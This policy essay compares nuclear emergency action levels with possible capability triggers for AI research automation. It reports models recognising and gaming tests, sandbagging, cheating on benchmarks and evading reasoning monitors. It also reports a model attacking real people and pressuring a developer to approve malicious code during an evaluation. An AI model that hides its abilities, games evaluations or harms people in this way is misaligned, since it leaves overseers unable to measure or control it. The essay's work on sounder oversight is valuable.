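A control room displays the stack monitor's reading continuously, so the crew can notice within moments that it has risen above the listed value. AI developers learn a model's score only when somebody runs a test. If their models' research ability passes a threshold the day after one test finishes, nobody may know until the next test is complete, and that test could take weeks to run.

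### When the declaration clock starts

A crew has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the indication is available to plant operators. Under NEI's 2022 draft, an operator is anyone on the staff qualified to judge whether an indication is valid and to compare it with the EALs, so a reading seen only by an unqualified visitor would not start the 15-minute period.

For EALs that depend on an analysis, such as a calculation of how fast coolant is leaking, the 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency starts when the result is available. A plant could delay a declaration by delaying the analysis, so the NRC expects plants to be able to start and finish these analyses within a reasonable time, for example by keeping people with the right skills on shift. This expectation is much vaguer than the 15-minute limit.

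Under the Alert EAL for liquid releases, which Revision 7 removed, staff could need several hours to determine whether a sample of liquid effluent implied an offsite dose above 10 millirem from an hour of exposure, the threshold for an Alert. NEI attributed the problem to insufficient vetting during the writing of Revision 6.

NEI had other reasons besides the delay. Liquid becomes diluted on its way to the site boundary, so a dose that high would almost certainly require damaged fuel, which would already have triggered other EALs. State and local officials would also respond to news of the release whether or not the plant declared an emergency. NEI evidently didn't object to every slow analysis, because it kept an Alert EAL that can depend on analysing field samples for the thyroid dose.

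### Whether a test lasting weeks could be a trigger

No serious evaluation of AI research ability would finish in 15 minutes, but the NRC chose that limit to suit reactor accidents, and a different danger could justify a different limit. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported, the time horizon of the best models grows by less than 5 percent in a week, so a government that planned to respond by sending inspectors would lose little by waiting a week for a good test. A week would be far too long if someone had stolen the model or it had escaped the developer's control, but a rule could require a declaration for those events without any test.

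NEI was also able to drop the liquid-sample EAL because faster indicators covered the same accident. Regulators have no established fast indicator that a model can automate research, so they may have to keep a slow test until they find one.

The wait could be shorter if AI triggers followed the nuclear rule that a crew should declare an emergency once a threshold is clearly about to be crossed. Suppose the threshold is 130 of 200 tasks, and a model has solved 120 of the first 150. It needs only 10 of the remaining 50, so the developer could declare then. This works only if evaluators run the tasks in random order. If short tasks finish first, the remaining ones will be harder and the early results will be misleading.

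### When developers test

Evaluators can test a saved copy of a model partway through training, which gives the earliest warning but probably understates what the finished model will do. They can also test a finished model before the company's staff use it, before its public release, or at set intervals afterwards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend matching how often each subject is reviewed to how fast it changes. They would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model that customers use through the developer's API.

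Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines periodic reporting with reporting triggered by events. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, each describing the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

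Those 30 days begin when the company makes its determination, not when the model is first used. The clock for a nuclear EAL that depends on an analysis is similar, except that the NRC expects the plant to finish the analysis in a reasonable time.

Testing more often can lower the quality of each test. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra time had allowed better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That was reasonable at the time, since a rushed test tends to produce a score that is too low, which can prevent a declaration just as a late score can.

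Outside evaluators usually see the evidence later. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive a risk report within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy guarantees this review only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has already concluded is past the threshold for automated research, though a trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. The guaranteed review therefore can't help discover that a model has crossed the threshold.

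Anthropic has allowed more outside review than its policy guarantees, but reviewers' access has varied widely. METR's assessment of the company's pace took more than eleven weeks on site. At the current rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 over that period. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". The review came out on October 20, which was 97 days after the report's coverage date.

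### Models in use before testing ends

Testing a model before public release makes sense for a danger such as help with biological weapons, because most people who might misuse the model can't use it until it is released. Automated AI research is different because the people who would use a model for it already work at the company and can start before release. Suppose they start using a new model four weeks before its tests finish, and run 1,000 copies that each do as much work per day as one researcher. By the time the tests finish, the copies will have done 28,000 researcher-days of work, about as much as 300 researchers would do by working every day for three months.

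In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. A rule that required tests only before public release would have missed the model with the higher score.

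Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, and its risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. GovAI points out that for less extensive uses, the reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring a test before a model's first use in research, but each test would delay the developer's use of its best model by several weeks.

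### How much can change between tests

If a time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

With d = 3.6 and a test every three months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests. Regulators could also allow for this growth when setting a threshold, as engineers do for instrument error. The last column below gives the reading at which a developer would have to declare to be sure of doing so before the horizon reached eight hours.

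| Time until the next result | Growth in the time horizon | Reading that would require a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 times | 7.7 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 6.6 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 4.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 2.1 hours |

Under Anthropic's reporting schedule, a change could go unreported for up to about seven months. A report can come out as much as 30 days after its coverage date, and the next can follow up to six months later, so the wait would be longest for a change just after the first report's coverage date. The company's duty to publish between reports would shorten the wait, provided it recognised the change.

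The details of METR's method have little effect on these factors. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time varied by less than 10 percent, which would put the three-month factor between 1.7 and 1.9. The pace of progress matters more. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, a six-month interval also gives a factor of 1.8, so the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024 allowed about as much growth then as a three-month interval allows now.

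Anthropic may have been late to declare that it had met its own threshold for faster research. In August, it reported that it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The report's coverage date was July 15, 118 days before Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers with access doubted it. If the models had crossed it by then, time horizons would have roughly doubled before anyone declared it.

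### Testing at each step

However, a finished model does not improve by itself. The smooth curve describes a series of models, and the best model's ability stays roughly level until a new model or tool arrives. Supporters of capability thresholds can therefore argue that the time between tests hardly matters if developers test whenever one arrives.

The releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 partly support them. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4, compared with the 1.6 that the smooth trend would have given. Weekly tests of Opus 4.5 during those months would have added nothing. A single test of Opus 4.6 before anyone used it would have detected the whole increase, though the error on its horizon is very wide.

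But large steps between models leave little chance for early warning. With a threshold of eight hours, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was below it and the estimate for the next model was well above it, with no measurement in between to prompt an early declaration. In its August report, Anthropic lists the chance that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment assessment. Its first policy had called for tests with a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in training scale. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it could not predict such buffers with confidence and relied on rough predictions instead.

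A model's capability can also rise between releases, as it did when Opus 4.5 ran CORE-Bench with different software and when Claude Mythos Preview improved without a change of name. A rule would therefore have to count new software, a much larger computing budget and further training as steps too. Developers change these constantly, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require a new certification.

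A general capability score is a poor guide to which changes matter. Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on the measure of substituting for researchers, but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, a lead thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a broad set of general skills because it was meant for internal work. A rule that required a new test only after a large rise in the index might not have required one for Model 2. It would be safer to require a test whenever a company starts using new weights for research. The rule could also require a shorter test after software changes and a full test at fixed intervals, in case many small changes have added up.

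### What a company could watch all the time

Even frequent tests would miss what a company does with its models between tests. Some of that activity already produces continuous data. A company can track how much computing power its AI agents use, how much code they contribute, how long they work without human intervention, and how quickly they complete experiments. None of these measures research ability directly, but all of them can show changes between evaluations.

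Anthropic calls its plan for logging critical AI development activity "eyes on everything". Its August report describes automated monitoring of internal use, with much of the monitoring done after the fact. A log can reveal an event long after it happened, whereas a control room display is useful because somebody is on duty to read it.

Two cases from Anthropic show that a problem can last a long time despite extensive monitoring. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. The Next Web reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A continuous AI indicator would need a qualified person with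 a duty to check it, and probably reminders. NEI suggests adding notes to plant procedures to remind staff to consult the emergency scheme, because people under stress may forget.

Outsiders have less chance to watch. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's internal data only during its visit. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions from the published assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason not to publish a live feed, but it doesn't rule out showing one to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality, or giving them AI-written summaries of it.

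A regulator might not need a live feed. State officials rely on a nuclear plant's staff to watch the stack monitor and call them. This arrangement has sometimes failed, as with the late and missing declarations of 2000 to 2009. An AI regulator could also leave the monitoring to the company, as long as the regulator could inspect the logs afterwards and establish when qualified staff first had the evidence.

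## Who can distort the reading

Radioactive gas produces the same reading whether or not an inspector is present. When a nuclear record is false, people have falsified it, usually because the true figure would have harmed their interests. An AI developer's staff could also falsify a test score, but the model can distort it too, because it may recognise the test and behave differently. A rule that attached consequences to the score would give the company, and perhaps the model, a reason to distort it.

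### Falsified records at TEPCO

In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator disclosed 29 suspected cases in which TEPCO had falsified inspection or repair records. They dated from the late 1980s and the 1990s and involved 13 reactors at three plants. Many concerned cracks that inspectors had found in reactor parts but TEPCO had left out of its reports. A former inspector for General Electric, a contractor, had alerted the government in 2000, and the investigation took two years.

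One falsification altered the test itself rather than just the paperwork. In 1991 and 1992, when TEPCO had to measure how much air leaked from the containment of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, workers pumped in compressed air during the tests to make the leak look smaller. The result would have been false even if the gauges were perfectly calibrated.

TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, the government suspended Unit 1 for a year, and by April 2003 all 17 of the company's reactors were shut down for inspections. Japan increased the penalties and legally required operators to carry out their own inspections. It also changed the rule that had encouraged the concealment. Running reactors had in effect been held to the standard for new ones, so honestly reporting a harmless crack could lead to a long and expensive shutdown. The change let plants assess a crack and keep running if it was small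 enough. TEPCO's 2002 disclosures were incomplete, and in 2007 it admitted to about 200 more cases of falsified data going back to 1977.

### Models that recognise tests

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how much it can do. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested.

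*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers beat its predecessors. These figures may be low, because scores depended on the wording of the question, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

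Neither result shows that models act on their suspicions. Anthropic tried to find out whether they do by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company discloses little about which way those choices went or how much they changed. The objection is fair, since a model that double-checks its work because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that hides something.

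In a small experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly by putting models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had been the most revealing change in an earlier experiment.

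These findings matter less for capability tests than one might think from the 96 percent figure. Most capability tests are obviously tests, but knowing this cannot give a model an ability it lacks, and the model may simply try its best. However, to underperform only on tests, a model has to recognise them, which current models can usually do.

A model's written suspicions that it is in a test are also a poor guide to its motives. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It pressured a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its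 targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of better training or because the models noticed the test.

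### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Models can do it when people instruct or train them to. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2025), a model told to do its best still scored lower after it came across a note giving it an incentive to do badly. Regulators do not yet know whether evaluators could always catch sandbagging.

Evaluators could not detect a distorted reading from the model's behaviour alone, according to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper from October 2026 by Mahran. The paper starts from the idea that any agent, human or machine, sorts what it perceives into classes and cannot respond differently to two things in the same class. For example, a judge who marks worked solutions but reads only the final digit can distinguish only ten kinds of solution. There are 20 kinds, because the reasoning behind each of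 the ten possible answers may be sound or flawed.

In Mahran's basic test, the judge shows the examinee a solution and accepts any reply with the same final digit. An examinee that misreads 8 as 3 must reply the same way to both, so it will fail on one of them if the judge tries both. An examinee that can also follow the reasoning may ignore it, and will then reply like one that can't. The judge can therefore detect an ability below the judge's own but not one above it.

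Guessing doesn't help the weak examinee for long. If it gives an answer of 3 with probability q, it gives 8 with probability at most 1 − q, so its chance of passing on both is at most

q × (1 − q) ≤ 1/4

With m independent tries at each, the chance is at most 1/4^m, or less than one in a thousand for five tries. Repetition can make evaluators as confident as they like in a lower bound on ability, but it never produces an upper bound, because a model that exactly imitates a weaker one gives the same replies to every question, however hard.

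The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A reply depends only on the current input, including any random seed, and not on memory of earlier questions.
- The examinee either distinguishes two inputs or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- A model that imitates a weaker one knows how the weaker one would reply and is able to work out those replies.
- To be sure of finding a weakness, evaluators must try every relevant pair of inputs, which is infeasible for a real model.

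The theory is also about telling inputs apart. A task may require this ability, but having it doesn't guarantee success. For example, a program that only copies its input passes Mahran's basic test but can't do anything useful. Mahran shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that any model would attempt it or could manage it.

Part of the result is close to a truism, since identical behaviour can't reveal a difference, but it still matters for a trigger. If a model scores below the threshold and the developer stays silent, everyone is assuming that the model tried to do well, which they don't need to assume when the score is high.

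In practice, concealment has been far from perfect. In one of several experiments Mahran reviews, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Honest models got worse, as expected, while models instructed to underperform improved significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one and found that a little further training on good examples often restored the hidden ability. The theorem does not cover these methods because they alter the model instead of asking it more questions. But they require access to the weights or the training process, which a regulator would have to obtain from the developer.

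Another method is to have a second model read the first one's written reasoning. Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) found that such a monitor missed 2 to 6 percent of successful sandbagging when the models were unaware of the monitor, and 16 to 36 percent when they knew about it. These detection rates are useful but may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

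A regulator could also treat signs of deception as an indicator. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) included sandbagging among the behaviours it tested in 18 models, and set a "yellow line" for deception beyond which developers should strengthen safeguards. Some reasoning models crossed it. No model crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, but a low score on that test is less reliable if the model sandbags.

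### Cheating

Models can also score too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have solved a hard problem. On the web-research test BrowseComp, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 looked online for the test's answers and tried to decrypt the test data, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

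Suppose a threshold is 65 percent and a model gets 135 of 200 tasks right, 12 of them by cheating. It scores 67.5 percent if the cheating counts and 61.5 percent if those tasks count as failures. Neither figure is right, because the model might have solved some of the 12 honestly. Fixing the flaws that allowed the cheating and rerunning those tasks would give a better answer, but it takes time and gives a developer that dislikes the first score a good excuse to delay. METR had the same scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

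Cheating also weakens the lower bound in Mahran's theory. A grader that sees only the final answer cannot distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that cheated. Telling them apart can take close reading. At first, peralice assumed that the automatic graders were wrongly accusing Fable 5.2, which seemed almost unbelievably honest, but then looked more closely and found that the model had described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code.

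### What developers control

Developers choose which tests to run, what to publish and what outsiders may see. They also increasingly use models to help with the testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the infrastructure for their own evaluations. A misaligned model in that position could sabotage the test itself instead of altering its answers.

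Anthropic's August risk report is a mild case of selective publication. METR found that the report understated how much the company's research had accelerated. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic admitted only in the private version that the speed-up might exceed a factor of 2. Nobody falsified anything, and Anthropic chose to show the private version to a critic. But a reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff did.

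The terms of an evaluator's access matter as much as the access itself. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The terms for the October review of misalignment were weaker, because Anthropic could veto the whole document. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed the document, the public might never have known that the review existed.

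The redacted report was still useful. The day after METR published it, Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion still rested on METR's estimate, which no outsider could have produced without the hidden evidence.

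Developers also have more room to distort a reading when nobody has fixed the number that triggers action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold for automated research. He agrees with its decision on biological weapons but asks what higher number would have changed that decision. He considers such close calls ultimately "a function of vibes".

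Tuning a model to a test is harder to detect than copying the test's tasks. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble those in a popular benchmark, and the score will then rise faster than the model's general ability. If Anthropic's models are less tuned than its competitors', as METR suggested they might be, the same score would reflect more general ability in an Anthropic model than in a competitor's.

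### What a mandatory trigger would change

Most of these pressures now push scores up. Customers and investors like high scores, so developers have reason to tune their models for them and to publish the best results. A mandatory trigger would reverse that incentive for whichever test it used. A company close to the threshold could skip the tuning, put less effort into elicitation, or classify borderline successes as cheating.

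The developer could also run the test several times and report only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 68 percent and the threshold is 65 percent. On a fresh set of 200 independent tasks, the model will score below the threshold about one time in six. If the developer runs five such sets, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting at least one score below the threshold to report. That score would be genuine, and an auditor who checked only that run would find nothing wrong.

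Companies have reason to overstate a model's abilities to customers and understate them to the government, so regulators can compare the two accounts. If a company advertises a model as an outstanding research engineer but reports to the government that it is a mediocre one, regulators should ask why. This check works only for models the company wants to sell, which excludes internal ones such as Anthropic's Model 2.

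A trigger could also affect how models behave. The law and the debate around it would probably appear in training data, so a model might learn that a certain score leads to restrictions. Whether this would change its behaviour depends on its training. The concern is reasonable because the model in Tice and colleagues' experiment responded to an incentive in a developer's note, but that was one model in an artificial setting.

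The strength of all these incentives depends on what follows a declaration. TEPCO hid cracks partly because reporting them could shut a reactor. A developer that only had to send a notice would have much less to gain from a false score than one that had to stop work.

### Testers, hidden tasks and penalties

Outside testers would help a great deal against a dishonest company. Supporters of binding thresholds can argue that these testers would remove the developer's choice over which result to report. METR's review of Anthropic's February report already shows some influence, since METR issued an updated version of the review that anticipated changes to the report. A law could strengthen testers' position by letting them give unredacted findings to the regulator. Outside testing would do less to stop the model from distorting the results, because the model can probably recognise an outsider's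 test as easily as the developer's.

Tasks that the developer has never seen prevent leaks and make tuning harder. But they don't disguise the test, and Li and colleagues found that models tended to recognise tests in every category studied. Evaluators could make recognition harder by building tasks from real requests by a company's researchers. The European Union's Code of Practice already requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins for uncertainty in the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026). It doesn't specify how large those margins should be.

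Comparing unlike measures is more promising. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that evaluators compare the sources and the model can't influence the others. The model's written reasoning is a weak second source because the model produces it along with the answer, and a log that the model can't edit is better.

This kind of check suits automated AI research unusually well. If a model scores poorly on research tests while the company's staff hand it more and more of their research, the logs will be inconsistent with the score. If it also underperforms at work, it isn't speeding up research much, so the danger is smaller for as long as that lasts. There is no such check for help with biological weapons, because evaluators hope that ability is never used. Even for AI research, the developer keeps the logs, so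 a company determined to mislead a regulator could falsify them as well as the score.

Penalties are meant to deter false reports, but their size matters less than the chance of being caught. If a false report has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, California's maximum fine of $1 million costs a company $100,000 on average. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to outweigh a pause that would cost $1 billion. Personal liability for executives might deter companies more, but no penalty will deter a model from distorting its own results.

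TEPCO's falsified inspection records came to light only because one former employee of a contractor was willing to write to the government. The regulator then gave his name to TEPCO. An AI law that relied on penalties would need to protect people like him, because the engineers who run the tests will often be the only ones who know about the four higher, unreported scores.

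## The properties a binding AI trigger would need

Protecting the engineers who run the tests helps only if the law attaches a duty to an indicator worth reporting honestly. The nuclear scheme and the record of AI testing suggest eight properties such an indicator should have. A regulator could check for each before making a declaration compulsory.

### Eight requirements

| Property | What a regulator could check | Nuclear practice for emergency action levels |
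|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity | Two teams with only the written rule would measure the same thing | Each EAL specifies what the crew must observe, often with a value and a duration |
| A known error bound | Evaluators can say how far off a reading might be, and repeat measurements bear them out | Relaxed, though strict for automatic safety equipment |
| A justified link to harm | Reviewers have accepted a written argument for the threshold | Strict about the argument, tolerant of large errors in the assumed weather |
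| Timely readings | Results arrive while the planned response can still work | Usually 15 minutes, sometimes longer if the plant documents the delay |
| Resistance to distortion | Auditors who try to lower the reading fail or get caught | Left mainly to inspections and penalties |
| An independent cross-check | Other evidence exists that would not be wrong for the same reason | Usual, but one valid EAL is enough for a declaration |
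| A rule for missing data | The rule gives an answer when there is no reading | Explicit for lost displays, lost power and unknown water levels |
| A tolerable rate of false alarms | Applied to past models, the rule would have produced few pointless declarations | NEI deletes EALs that prove too sensitive |

Naming a test is not enough to define a quantity. Costa treats a test result roughly as

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

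where h is one version of one test, the protocol covers the prompts and agent software, and the judge is whoever or whatever grades the answers. Replacing an AI judge can change the scores of identical answers. A law that required a declaration at "a time horizon of 20 hours" and specified nothing else would leave all of these choices to the developer.

Companies will also have reasons to reinterpret whatever the law specifies. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which concerns a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their activities, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way even when they disagree about how much an activity helps. A trigger should meet the same standard, so that people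 who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on whether it has crossed the threshold.

A mandatory declaration needs a defined quantity, because without one nobody could show that a developer had broken the rule. It also needs a rule for missing data, or a developer could avoid declaring by not running the test. Readings have to arrive in time for somebody to act on them. The trigger also needs an argument linking the reading to harm, though a rough one may be enough. Koessler and colleagues describe how to construct it: decide how much risk is acceptable, map the routes from a capability to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk becomes too high. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in this indirect way to decide which safety measures are adequate. For automated AI research, nobody can yet put reliable numbers on the routes to harm.

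The nuclear scheme is less strict about the error bound, the cross-check and the rate of false alarms, and how far an AI rule could relax them depends on what a declaration leads to. But an AI trigger would have to meet a higher standard than the nuclear one for resistance to distortion, because the developer, and perhaps the model, may have reason to lower the score.

### The EU's computing threshold

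EU law already has a bright line for AI. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and, as Koessler and colleagues note, Article 55 places stricter requirements on its developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The duty to notify is therefore fixed, and the Commission exercises judgment afterwards in deciding how to treat the model.

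As a quantity to measure, training compute is hard to beat. A common approximation for ordinary language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer must notify. The parameter and token counts are both in the developer's plans before training starts.

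Governments chose computing power as the trigger because it can be estimated before training begins. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains that a rule based on capabilities would be more direct, but that people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained or even released. He also expected a rule based on computing power to impose a light burden, since only a few companies could afford training runs that large, and each would do one or two a year. But he assumed that more computing power and data would keep producing better models, and conceded that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for such a rule.

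The threshold now errs in both directions. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 operations, already twice the EU figure, and he thought a run of 2 × 10^29 might be possible by 2030. A threshold that GPT-4 exceeded can't distinguish a model that automates research from one that merely helps with it. Belfield expected governments to raise such thresholds over time so that they covered only a few systems, but raising them makes it more likely that they will miss a model that can automate research. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, and a developer could reach it without notifying anyone.

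A crude filter is acceptable for the EU's purpose of deciding which developers must do extra safety work. It would make a poor emergency alarm, because the Commission mostly learns from a notification that a company has trained another large model.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that takes account of better algorithms as well as more compute. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If the model gave the i-th correct token a probability of pᵢ, then over N tokens

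loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both measures.

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction of further transformative capabilities as models enter a loss window of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token in that window is about one half. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He left the industry to set the value of the first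 limit.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the broader case for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would evolve, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since Pachocki had at least named something measurable, but a limit without a number or an enforcer doesn't bind anybody yet.

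Loss has advantages as an indicator. Engineers can track it during training, and a score for predicting text doesn't depend on prompts, tools or agent software. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, includes a reaction from a METR employee who considered loss much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

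Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning. This is the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica reports that he also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

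A trigger based on loss would have registered almost no change while OpenAI developed its reasoning models. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress such a limit would miss. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the underlying model's loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the result carried over to the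 leading closed models, their scores would still rise by about 14 points in two years under a fixed limit, compared with 27 without one. Ivanov cautions that it might not carry over, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put far more effort into everything else.

Pachocki's single window is hard to apply across companies because loss per token depends on how each company's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.70. If the other's splits it into 1,250, the loss per token is 0.56, and that model appears to be well past the window. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so this comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. Dividing the total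 loss by something that doesn't depend on the software, such as the number of characters, and testing every model on the same text would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

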